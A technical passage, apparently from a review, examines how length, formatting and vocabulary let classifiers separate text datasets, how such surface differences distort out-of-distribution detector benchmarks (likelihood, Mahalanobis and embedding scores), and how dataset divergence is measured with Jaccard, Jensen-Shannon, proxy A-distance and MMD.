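*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) reports a larger gap between word counts and a stronger model. It compares C4 and FineWeb, two language-model training datasets filtered in similar ways from the same web crawl. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, identified the source of 63.5% of texts, where chance is 50%. A small neural network that read the full text identified 87.4%. Two machine-learning researchers who first studied sample texts averaged 63%, so reading samples by hand would also have missed most of the difference.

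It is safer to treat a probe's held-out score as an estimated lower bound on how well two datasets can be told apart, because a better classifier could score higher. For the same reason, a distance between datasets calculated from a classifier's error depends on the choice of classifier.

### Narrower probes

A probe that uses all words picks up both style and topic. Auditors could partly separate the two by training a series of probes on the same pair, starting with very little information and adding more each time. No published audit appears to have done this in full for a text OOD pair, so this scheme is a proposal that combines parts researchers have used elsewhere.

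The auditor would start with a probe that uses only the length of each text. The second probe would use punctuation and capital letters, measured per word so that they don't reintroduce length. The third would add function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which reflect a sentence's grammar more than its subject. The last would use every word. If length alone gives 0.98, a detector that scores highly on that pair may have measured only length. If the first three probes stay near 0.6 and the last reaches 0.95, the separation depends mainly on content words and so, most likely, on topic.

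*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a similar short series of baselines for another task. Its test set, XSTest, contains safe and unsafe requests to a chatbot, written so that both use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in the safe request "How can I kill a Python process?" Length gave an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance. Single words gave 0.679, word pairs 0.680, and sequences of three to five characters 0.728.

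*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) also found that length and casing contributed little. Its classifiers used neural embeddings of the user's messages to predict which of three collections a chatbot conversation came from. Accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 33.3% by chance. It was 71.9% with all the messages in lower case, and 38.8% with only the number of turns and the number of words. High accuracy on the full text therefore need not depend on length.

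Formatting can matter much more. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and extra spaces from C4 and FineWeb, their neural network's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. A bag-of-words probe would have missed this difference because it ignores layout. Sun and colleagues kept formatting elements such as headings, bold type and bullet points, and replaced the rest of each chatbot's answer with filler. The classifier still identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time. The punctuation stage of the proposed series should therefore include line breaks and markup where a dataset has them.

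For the function-word stage, the auditor has to hide the content words. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) did so by replacing every word outside a standard list of function words with a placeholder. It also made a version with the function words hidden instead, and a third with every word replaced by its part of speech. The number of placeholders still reveals the length of a text, so a probe should use proportions instead of totals.

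In *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019) classified sentences from gothic novels, philosophy books and pulp science fiction, with proper nouns hidden throughout. The classifier reached 86% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. It reached 75% when nouns, verbs and adjectives were also replaced by their part of speech, and 80% when only those three kinds of word were left. Style and content are each nearly sufficient on their own, so the 86% can't sensibly be divided between them. An auditor who saw only the 75% might correctly conclude that the genres differ in style, but would miss that they also differ in subject.

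Because of this overlap, tests of an OOD benchmark should also run the series in reverse. If a probe using only content words scores as high as the full probe, then topic alone is enough to separate the pair, regardless of how well function words separate it.

Function words can also vary with topic. Wang's survey cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Wang concludes that no feature is independent of topic by itself, because its independence also depends on how the researcher encodes and scores it and how the test divides the texts. The question words that distinguish TREC, one of the OOD datasets, also appear on many lists of function words.

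*Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities* (2022) dealt with such leaks by discarding features. It kept measures such as white space, punctuation and vocabulary variety, but left out specific words. It also used a dictionary that sorts words into categories, but dropped the categories that reveal a subject, such as religion or eating. A stricter version dropped sentiment too. That precaution seems sensible for a pair with a sentiment dataset, since words of praise bear directly on the ID labels.

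Researchers can also equalise a feature across datasets instead of hiding it. For two of their collections, Suh and Chang selected subsets with the same mix of topics, purposes and kinds of follow-up, and with matching numbers of turns and tokens. Accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 74.9%, with chance at 50%. The remaining difference lies in something their categories do not capture, which could be style or finer distinctions of topic. A high score after matching on broad topics therefore does not prove that style is responsible.

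### Faults that distort the result

A few tokens that occur in only one dataset can raise the score considerably. In one of Suh and Chang's collections, personal names had been replaced with numbered placeholders, which appeared in 28.2% of conversations. Another had privacy tags in 50.2%. Suh and Chang deleted these tokens before their main test, and putting them back raised the three-way accuracy from 72.5% to 78.7%. Whether to delete such tokens depends on the purpose, though running the probe both ways takes little effort. A detector is tested on the original files, so a probe on those files measures the shortcuts available to it. A probe on cleaned files measures the shortcuts that would remain if the benchmark's builders removed the tokens.

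If copies of one text fall on both sides of the split between training and test, the probe is tested on text it was trained on, which can inflate its score. Exact copies are easy to remove, as Suh and Chang did within and across their collections, one of which contained another. Related texts need more care, such as newsgroup posts that quote one another or inference examples that share a premise. Tsatsos kept each type of safe request on the same side of the split as its unsafe counterpart, so that no probe was tested on a type of request it had trained on.

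Edited data can instead lower the score. If an original review is in the training part with the label "ID" and its edited copy is in the test part, nearly all the words they share count towards wrongly labelling the copy "ID". The score may then understate how different the edited reviews are. Keeping each original and its copy in the same part avoids this.

Unequal numbers of ID and OOD texts affect accuracy more than AUROC. If 95% of the texts are OOD, a probe that always answers "OOD" is 95% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5. Mansour and Heckel, as well as Suh and Chang, tested on equal numbers of texts from each source, so their accuracies are easy to interpret. Gero and colleagues balanced only their training sentences. Science fiction made up 64% of their test sentences, so always answering "science fiction" would have been 64% accurate. Their classifier without content words did more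 than favour that genre, though, since it got at least 72% of the sentences right in each of the three genres. Word counts are now a common check on other detection benchmarks, including those for membership inference (whether a text was in a model's training data) and malicious requests. For malicious requests, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00. Readers need the class sizes to interpret accuracies like these. Imbalance can also make the probe worse, since it has few examples from which to learn the vocabulary of the smaller set.

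Small samples cause two errors. A probe trained on few texts misses differences that it would learn from more data. Suh and Chang's accuracy rose from 65.3% with 400 conversations per collection to 72.5% with 40,000. The estimate is also unstable when there are few test texts. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 60 ID and 60 OOD texts has a standard error of about 0.045, so another sample could easily give 0.70 or 0.80. With 600 of each, the standard error is about 0.014.

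Chance variation hardly matters for the sentiment and inference results of Arora and colleagues, which are very close to 1, although the SST-2 and RTE validation sets they used hold only a few hundred texts each. It matters more for smaller differences. They measured the separation between fiction and *Slate* twice, once with each as the ID set, and got 0.927 and 0.942. The data should be the same both times, so the gap probably comes from the random split. Repeating the split many times would average out this variation. But the repetitions would reuse the same texts, so an interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow, as Tsatsos points out about his own eight-part test.

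## Do detectors actually rely on these surface differences?

Surface features separate most of the standard pairs, but a detector's score may not depend on them. If it does, this can raise or lower the detector's measured performance. For example, if a detector scores long texts as more familiar, a benchmark with long OOD texts will make it look worse than it is.

### Rankings that come out backwards

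The word-count sentiment classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 usually wrongly scored SST-2 film reviews as more out-of-distribution than newsgroup posts, giving an AUROC of 0.17. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.90 on the same texts. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the newsgroup posts, the word-count classifier also flagged nearly all the film reviews, while RoBERTa flagged 22%.

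Flipping the sign of the word-count score would give an AUROC of 0.83, but an operator without OOD examples would have no reason to flip it. The flip would also lower the same classifier's AUROC on the Multi30K image captions from 0.77 to 0.23.

Two other classifiers averaged word vectors instead of adding them up and still scored only 0.19 and 0.30, so the large totals that long texts can build up in a word-count classifier can't be the whole explanation. Newsgroup vocabulary may happen to fall well inside one of the sentiment classes. Older networks that use word order scored between 0.44 and 0.74, and the pretrained transformers between 0.82 and 0.90. The data were the same each time, so these differences come from the detectors. The experiment doesn't show whether RoBERTa responded to topic, length or format.

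### Why likelihood favours short texts

Adding tokens to a text can never raise its total log-probability, so a detector that uses this total tends to score longer texts as more anomalous. Suppose a 230-token IMDB review has a perplexity of 20 and a 19-token SST-2 extract has a perplexity of 50. The extract is less predictable, with an average surprise of 3.9 per token against 3.0 for the review. But the review's total log-probability is about −689 and the extract's is about −74, so the detector scores the review as far more anomalous. The extract would need a perplexity above 10¹⁵ to match the review's total.

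This is why the total log-probability had an AUROC near 0 in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* when IMDB was in-distribution and SST-2 was out-of-distribution. With perplexity, the comparison is between 3.9 and 3.0, which puts the two invented texts in the right order.

Larger language models have the same problem. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral with 20 Newsgroups as the ID set. The table gives their AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 next to average text lengths from Chen and colleagues (2022), who report an average of 289 for 20 Newsgroups.

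| OOD set | Average length | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| RTE | 48 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| IMDB | 230 | 0.755 | 1.000 |

The likelihood score fails almost completely when the OOD texts are much shorter than the ID texts, but works moderately well when the lengths are similar. Likelihood results with Mistral and a larger Llama 2 were within 0.02 of these. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the failures to length.

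They recommend the likelihood ratio instead, which compares a pretrained model with a copy fine-tuned on the ID data. Its logarithm is

$$\log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Fine-tuning should make ID text more probable, which gives it a low score. But the score is a sum over tokens, so it can also depend on length. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1, regardless of the dataset, a 289-token newsgroup post would score −28.9 and a 19-token film-review extract −1.9, so the ratio would separate them by length alone. Length works against the plain likelihood on this pair but could help the ratio, so the perfect results on SST-2 and RTE don't rule out a length effect. The results on IMDB and CLINC are better evidence that the ratio detects something other than length. IMDB texts are closer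 in length to newsgroup posts, and CLINC's ID and OOD requests are about equally long. On CLINC, the ratio reached 0.917 and the likelihood 0.821.

Dividing by length is the simpler remedy, and it usually helps. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) compared uncertainty scores with and without this division for translation and speech recognition. Division improved error detection and OOD detection in all cases but one, when an English–German translation system received French sentences. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the system copies most French words into its output but occasionally fails to copy one, which sharply raises the uncertainty. A longer sentence gives more chances for this to happen, and dividing by length reduces the effect on the score.

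Perplexity can also be lower for out-of-distribution texts than for in-distribution ones, for reasons unrelated to total length. Ren and colleagues trained a summariser on the news dataset XSum and found that its summaries of articles from another dataset, CNN/DailyMail, had lower perplexity than those for XSum. On the antonym examples of Arora and colleagues, where the hypothesis repeats most of the premise, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.045. Averaging over tokens does not remove every effect of length, because a model has little context for the first few tokens of a text, and these make up a larger share of a short text.

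### Adding and shuffling words

Changing the texts gives more direct evidence about what a detector responds to. Arora and colleagues created both the ID and OOD texts for a test by appending unrelated passages to SST-2 examples. The ID passages came from Wikipedia articles, and the OOD passages came from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The passages were 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 words long on both sides, so their length did not distinguish ID from OOD.

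Perplexity separated the two sides better as the passages got longer, and MSP responded less. Perplexity can therefore detect a difference in background text that has nothing to do with the sentiment label or with length. The experiment doesn't show whether perplexity responds to subject or style, since encyclopedia articles and online comments differ in both. In a companion test, the researchers moved news categories from the ID side to the OOD side, ten at a time, and MSP was the more sensitive score. Model size may matter too. MSP separated IMDB from Yelp much better with a larger RoBERTa than with the base model, and the researchers suspect that the larger model had learned some of the background features.

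*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested whether making text nonsensical affects OOD detectors. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven categories of news headlines and used ten other categories as OOD. They then randomly redistributed the words among the headlines in each category, keeping the number of words in each headline the same. The resulting headlines are nonsense, but each contains only words from its own category.

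| Detector | Original OOD headlines | Shuffled ID headlines | Shuffled OOD headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.742 | 0.590 | 0.805 |
| Energy score | 0.776 | 0.601 | 0.849 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.801 | 0.676 | 0.887 |

In each column, the detector has to distinguish the texts from the original ID headlines. The energy score is another score computed from the classifier's outputs. All eight detectors in the study did poorly on shuffled ID headlines, with AUROCs from 0.506 to 0.676, and all did better on shuffled OOD headlines. Both shuffled sets are equally senseless and average about ten words per headline, so the difference in performance must come mainly from vocabulary. Baran and colleagues conclude that the models still tend to behave like bag-of-words classifiers.

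That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, many of the words that distinguish these categories are legitimate clues to their topics. Second, the shuffling dealt out each category's words at random across its headlines. This changed both the order of the words and which words appeared together, so an unusual headline could become more typical of its category. Shuffling the words within each headline would isolate the effect of order.

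In the same study, a length gap may have helped one detector and hurt another. With the headlines as ID, the nearest-neighbour score did better on full IMDB reviews (0.998) than on SST-2 extracts of about ten words (0.964). ViM, which combines embeddings with classifier outputs, did worse on the full reviews (0.906) than on the extracts (0.960). Both OOD sets are film reviews, so length is a plausible reason for these differences. The researchers suspect that ViM is sensitive to long texts when the classifier has trained on short ones.

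### Comparing texts of similar length

Length matching leaves the texts unedited but changes which ones are included in the comparison. Saghir (2026) applied it to four tasks in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. The OOD texts were toxic messages to a chatbot (ToxicChat), prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety rules (Jailbreak), hateful tweets (HateSpeech) and spam text messages (Spam). The ID texts were the ordinary examples from the same collections.

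All the scores came from the internal representations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model:

- CED-1C starts from a text's Mahalanobis distance to the ID data and adjusts it using the distances of selected ID texts, alone and joined to the text.
- Input-D²H measures how widely the representations of a text's tokens scatter and how far they drift between layers. Less scatter and drift counts as more anomalous.
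- Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from the ID average fluctuates from layer to layer.
- Trajectory radius is a Mahalanobis distance based on nine features that describe how the representations change through the network.

To match lengths, Saghir pooled the ID and OOD texts, divided them by token count into ten bins of roughly equal size, and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin that contained both. For example, a bin with 15 ordinary messages and 5 spam messages would contribute 5 of each. Saghir then calculated the AUROC over all the texts drawn and averaged it over five random draws. The table shows the AUROC before and after matching.

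| | ToxicChat | Jailbreak | HateSpeech | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD length relative to ID | 2.29 | 3.27 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| CED-1C | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.890 → 0.828 |
| Input-D²H | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.919 → 0.530 |
| Input-TV | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.528 → 0.805 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.379 → 0.395 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

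Input-D²H looked like the best detector of spam before matching but was close to chance afterwards. On Jailbreak, it fell from 0.836 to slightly below chance. Input-TV improved on Spam from near chance to 0.805, so a length difference can hide a useful signal as well as create a false one. This may be because Input-TV averages representations over all the tokens in a text. Averages over more tokens vary less, which could make long texts look more typical. Spam messages were more than twice as long as ordinary ones, so this effect would have offset whatever else made them unusual.

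HateSpeech is a check on the method because its hateful and ordinary tweets were already about equally long. Matching changed no score there by more than 0.04. The large changes all occurred on tasks with large length differences.

Matching by length also changes the mix of texts, so the drop in a score is not due to length alone. In the trajectory analysis, matching kept only 30% of the Spam texts, or 59 of each kind. These were relatively long ordinary messages and relatively short spam, which may be harder to tell apart for reasons other than length. Some length differences also remain within bins, although varying the number of bins from 5 to 20 changed the AUROC of the trajectory radius by at most 0.021. Saghir also adapted the first three scores from other settings. The original versions of Input-D²H and Input-TV analyse a model's generated answers, so these results are only weak evidence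 of how well the published methods work on that task.

Zhang and colleagues' results include an exception on the same collection of text messages. The plain likelihood of their smaller Llama 2 detected spam better than the likelihood ratio did, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.866. They suggest that this is because spammers misspell words to get past filters. Length is another likely reason, since longer messages have lower total likelihoods. In Saghir's length-matched comparison, the average surprise per token had an AUROC of only 0.298 on Spam, so spam was usually more predictable. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that much of the 0.960 came from length.

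Some detectors work well even without length differences. Saghir also computed a nearest-neighbour score from Qwen3's final-layer embeddings, with lengths matched by word count. It separated sports news from world news with an AUROC of 0.904, and reached 0.921 on ROSTD, a set of requests to a dialogue system.

### Useful features, wrong ranking

After length matching, the trajectory radius still ranked OOD texts as less anomalous than ID texts on HateSpeech and ToxicChat. To check whether the nine features lacked the necessary information, Saghir trained a linear classifier on labelled examples from both tasks and tested it on held-out texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.644 on HateSpeech, compared with 0.444 for the distance score on the same features and texts. On ToxicChat, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457.

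The explanation is that a distance score depends on the spread of a group as well as its centre. If a group has mean ν and covariance C, its average squared distance from the ID reference mean μ is

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(PC)$$

P is nearly the inverse of the covariance matrix of the ID reference data. The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference mean, and the second measures how widely the group is spread around its own centre.

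An invented example with a single feature shows how the ranking can reverse. The ID values are −3, −3, 1 and 5, with a mean of 0, and the OOD values are 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5, with a mean of 2. A classifier that treats higher values as OOD ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75. A detector that treats values farther from 0 as OOD ranks only 4 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.25, because three of the four ID values are farther from 0 than any OOD value. The average squared distance from 0 is 11 for the ID values, all of it from their spread around the mean. For the OOD values it is 4.125, of which 4 comes from the distance of their mean from 0 and 0.125 from spread.

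The hateful tweets followed this pattern. On the held-out texts, their centre raised the average squared distance by 0.38 compared with ordinary tweets, but their tighter spread lowered it by 2.08. Spam had a more distant centre and a wider spread, and the distance score ranked it in the intended direction.

Saghir then tested the role of spread by moving the OOD points towards or away from their centre until both groups had the same spread. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. On Spam it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636, because the OOD points' wide spread had helped the detector. The adjustment can't fix a detector, since it requires knowing which texts are OOD, and it may create feature values that no real text would produce. It also doesn't explain why hateful tweets cluster more tightly.

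The reversal recurred on two further datasets. It was small with toxic online comments as OOD, where the AUROC was 0.467 (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487). With ironic tweets as OOD, the AUROC was 0.435, while a classifier trained on labelled data reached 0.614. But the reversal is not general, since of ten other datasets that Saghir checked, five had AUROCs clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The evidence for the reversals also comes from small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

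### Do embeddings encode length?

Likelihood depends on length by definition. A distance score depends on length only if the embeddings do, which varies between models. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the writers and topics were the same at every length. They then measured the average cosine similarity between the comments' embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

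With DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model, the average similarity rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words. With BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, also trained to do this, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. A model trained to compare sentences can therefore still produce embeddings that are sensitive to length.

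The DeBERTa similarities changed to 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150 after Liu and Shu subtracted the corpus's average embedding. This subtraction is close to the first step in computing a Mahalanobis distance. They explain that very short and very long comments each occupy their own region away from the average. A distance-based detector using such embeddings could therefore flag a text for its length alone, although Liu and Shu did not test OOD detectors.

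In some models, a single dimension of the embedding tracks length. SONAR turns a sentence into 768 numbers, one per dimension, from which it can reconstruct the text. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of how paraphrases affect image segmentation, found that one dimension had a correlation of −0.956 with the token count across 790 texts. For 100 randomly chosen dimensions, the correlation averaged 0.20 in absolute value.

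*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no such dimension in another embedding model. Across 4,410 examples, none of the embedding's 368 dimensions or its principal components correlated strongly with length. This makes a simple length coordinate unlikely, but many weakly correlated components could still predict length together. Because principal components are uncorrelated with one another, the shares of length variance they explain can be summed. If each of 368 components had a correlation of only 0.05 with length, together they would explain 92% of its variance. Ruling this out would take a probe that uses all the components at once.

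Training also affects how much length information a model keeps. *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models* (2021) trained probes to predict a text's length from the representations of models that judge whether two texts match. For two older models, BiMPM and ESIM, the probes became much more accurate after training on the matching task. The length bias was weaker in BERT, a pretrained transformer.

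### Evidence from the standard pairs

Chen and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence for a standard pair. They tested SST-2 against IMDB using Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa embeddings, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the SST-2 texts. The detector wrongly accepted 0.01% of the IMDB reviews when it used the original pretrained model, and 91% after that model was fine-tuned on SST-2.

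The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had removed general information about the text, including its length. At several stages of fine-tuning, they trained one probe to predict sentence length from the embeddings and another to recognise sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both probes became less accurate as fine-tuning went on. The AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also fell, while accuracy on the sentiment task tended to rise.

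This fits the idea that the detector had been using length, but it doesn't separate length from the other features that fine-tuning removes. Performance on the swapped-word probe also fell, though spotting swapped words seems unlikely to help much in recognising IMDB reviews. The researchers also tried training methods that better preserve the pretrained features. Across four pairs with background shift, the best of these methods lowered the average share of OOD texts let through from 81% to 60%, compared with 30% for the original pretrained model. This supports the view that the lost features mattered, but it doesn't show which ones.

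Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the detector relies on length. The researchers tested the pretrained detector on five OOD sets of short texts: TREC-10, WMT16, Multi30K, RTE and SNLI. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, it misclassified an average of 0.01% of the OOD texts as ID. With SST-2 as ID, it misclassified 36%. The OOD sets are much closer in average length to SST-2 than to 20 Newsgroups. But newsgroup posts also differ from these sets in subject and layout, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to length.

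No one seems to have published length-matched results for these standard pairs. Matching SST-2 and IMDB by length would be difficult because few IMDB reviews are as short as an SST-2 extract. Researchers could instead cut the reviews to the lengths of SST-2 extracts and run the pretrained detector again. If the detector still rejected nearly all the reviews, it could separate the pair without the length difference. If it accepted most of them, length would be the most likely explanation for its near-perfect score, although cutting a review also removes some of its content.

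## How is the overlap between two text datasets measured?

A labelled probe is one way to measure the difference between two datasets. Researchers use many others, mostly to choose training data, adapt models to new kinds of text, or predict how much accuracy a model will lose on that text. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work and compares twelve measures. Some measures use only lists of words, while others use word frequencies, a classifier's errors or embeddings, so two datasets can look alike on one measure and far apart on another.

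### Shared words and phrases

The simplest approach compares vocabularies. If A is the set of different words in one dataset and B the set in the other, their Jaccard similarity is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the ID vocabulary is "the", "film", "was" and "dull", and the OOD vocabulary is "the", "soup", "was" and "cold". Two of the six different words appear in both vocabularies, so the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. The formula also works for n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words.

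Jaccard similarity ignores frequency, so a word that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs ten thousand times. It also depends on the size of the datasets. If a training set has 50,000 different words and a test set has 5,000, all of which occur in the training set, the similarity is only 0.10. Term vocabulary overlap divides the number of shared words by the size of the test vocabulary, which gives 1 in this case. But it also depends on size, because a larger training set will contain more of any test set's words.

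Ren and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to support their division of summarisation test sets into near and far OOD. The ID dataset was XSum, a set of BBC articles. They classed news from other publishers as near OOD, and online stories and conversations as far OOD. The table gives each test set's similarity to the XSum training texts, in per cent. The last column is the geometric mean of the other four.

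| Test set | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, held-out articles | 32.4 | 13.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail (near) | 31.1 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Newsroom (near) | 28.8 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Reddit TIFU, informal stories (far) | 17.2 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| ForumSum, conversations (far) | 18.0 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| SAMSum, conversations (far) | 10.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

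The two groups are clearly separate, but part of the gap may come from size, since a collection of short chats contains fewer distinct words than a collection of news articles.

The first row shows why a Jaccard value needs a same-source baseline. Held-out XSum articles have a Jaccard overlap of only 32.4% with the XSum training texts, so the 31.1% for CNN/DailyMail is almost the same as the baseline.

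Yet XSum and CNN/DailyMail are easy to tell apart. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression on embeddings to distinguish XSum from general web text, and its score separated XSum from CNN/DailyMail with an AUROC of 0.997. Formatting may be part of the reason. Some of the CNN/DailyMail articles reproduced in their paper contain the phrase "Scroll down for video" and have picture captions run into the text. A few recurring phrases like these hardly change a Jaccard similarity, but they could reveal the source of many articles.

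### Word frequencies

Jensen-Shannon divergence takes frequency into account. Let P(w) be the share of all words in one dataset that are the word w, and Q(w) the share in the other. The measure compares each distribution with their average, M:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two datasets' word frequencies runs from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the datasets have no words in common. Suppose each dataset contains only the words "film" and "food", in proportions of 75% to 25% in one and 25% to 75% in the other. The average frequency of each word across the two datasets is 50%, and the divergence is 0.19. The Jaccard similarity is 1 because the vocabularies are the same.

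Each half of the formula is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure that can also compare P with Q directly. The direct comparison fails if a word occurs in the first dataset but not in the second, because the formula then divides by zero. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because any word that occurs in either dataset has a positive share in the average.

The measure treats "film" and "movie" as no more alike than "film" and "soup". It also pools all the words in a dataset, so it loses the boundaries between texts. Cutting every IMDB review into single sentences would leave the word frequencies unchanged, so the divergence between the reviews and the sentences would be 0, although length alone would separate most of them. Preprocessing can hide further differences. Kashyap and colleagues removed very frequent words such as "the" and "of" before calculating the divergence,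 a common step that discards much of the evidence about style.

Wasserstein distance can measure a difference in length directly, as the smallest average change that would turn one set of values into the other. If two ID texts have 10 and 20 words and two OOD texts have 40 and 60, the changes are 30 and 40, and the distance is 35. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) uses this distance to compare human-written text from several sources on ten features. Four sources stood out from the rest, mainly in features such as the number of tokens and syllables.

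### The error of a classifier

The proxy A-distance turns the error of a labelled probe into a distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give the formula as

$$d = 2(1-2e)$$

where e is the share of held-out texts that the classifier assigns to the wrong dataset. With equal numbers of texts from each, guessing gives an error of 0.5 and a distance of 0. An error of 0.34 gives 0.64, and an error of 0.01 gives 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. Kashyap and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, so their values are half as large.

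The formula approximates a quantity from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models transfer between kinds of text or image. Each classifier in a chosen family labels some share of the OOD texts as OOD, and some share of the ID texts as OOD. The quantity is twice the largest gap between these two shares that any classifier in the family can achieve. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of each side labels 99% of the OOD texts and 1% of the ID texts as OOD, so its gap is 0.98, and doubling that gives 1.96.

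The distance depends heavily on the family of classifiers used. For the web datasets C4 and FineWeb, the accuracy of Mansour and Heckel's word-count classifier corresponds to a distance of 0.54, and that of their neural network to 1.50. Near the top of the range, where most of the standard cross-dataset pairs probably lie, even a large relative drop in error barely changes the distance. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% raises it only from 1.96 to 1.996.

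The classifier two-sample test uses the same kind of probe to ask whether two samples could come from one distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, compare the classifier's accuracy t on n held-out examples with chance. If the distributions are the same, t approximately follows a normal distribution:

$$t \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{4n}\Big)$$

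With 400 test texts, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is 0.025, so an accuracy of 0.56 is 2.4 standard deviations above chance and unlikely to be luck. With 40,000 test texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.0025, and an accuracy of 0.506 would be just as significant. For a benchmark pair such as SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, the accuracy is more informative than the p-value because the two datasets are already known to come from different distributions.

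The test can detect that two datasets differ but can't identify the kind of difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers on different subjects from the same machine-learning conference. With 138 to 394 test papers, their neural-network version detected the difference in every repetition for all five pairs of subjects, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience. When both samples were papers on Bayesian methods, it reported a difference in only 0.2% of repetitions. Papers from one conference have much the same form, so the test was probably responding to subject. It would give the same result for a difference in punctuation between two datasets.

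### Similarity between embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings. It requires a kernel, a function k that gives a high value to two similar embeddings and a low value to two dissimilar ones. The usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{ID},\text{ID}) + \overline{k}(\text{OOD},\text{OOD}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{ID},\text{OOD})$$

where each term with a bar is the average similarity over all pairs of different texts. If the average is 0.8 within the ID set, 0.7 within the OOD set and 0.3 between them, the squared discrepancy is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9. If texts from different sets were as similar as texts from the same set, it would be about 0. MMD is closely related to the classifier test. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that testing a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test with a kernel built from the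 classifier's decisions.

MMD can account for the similarity between "film" and "movie" if the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, represents them similarly. But MMD is also affected by whatever else the encoder represents. For example, the MMD between long comments and shortened versions of them could be large with DeBERTa, whose embeddings Liu and Shu found to be sensitive to length, and small with mpnet.

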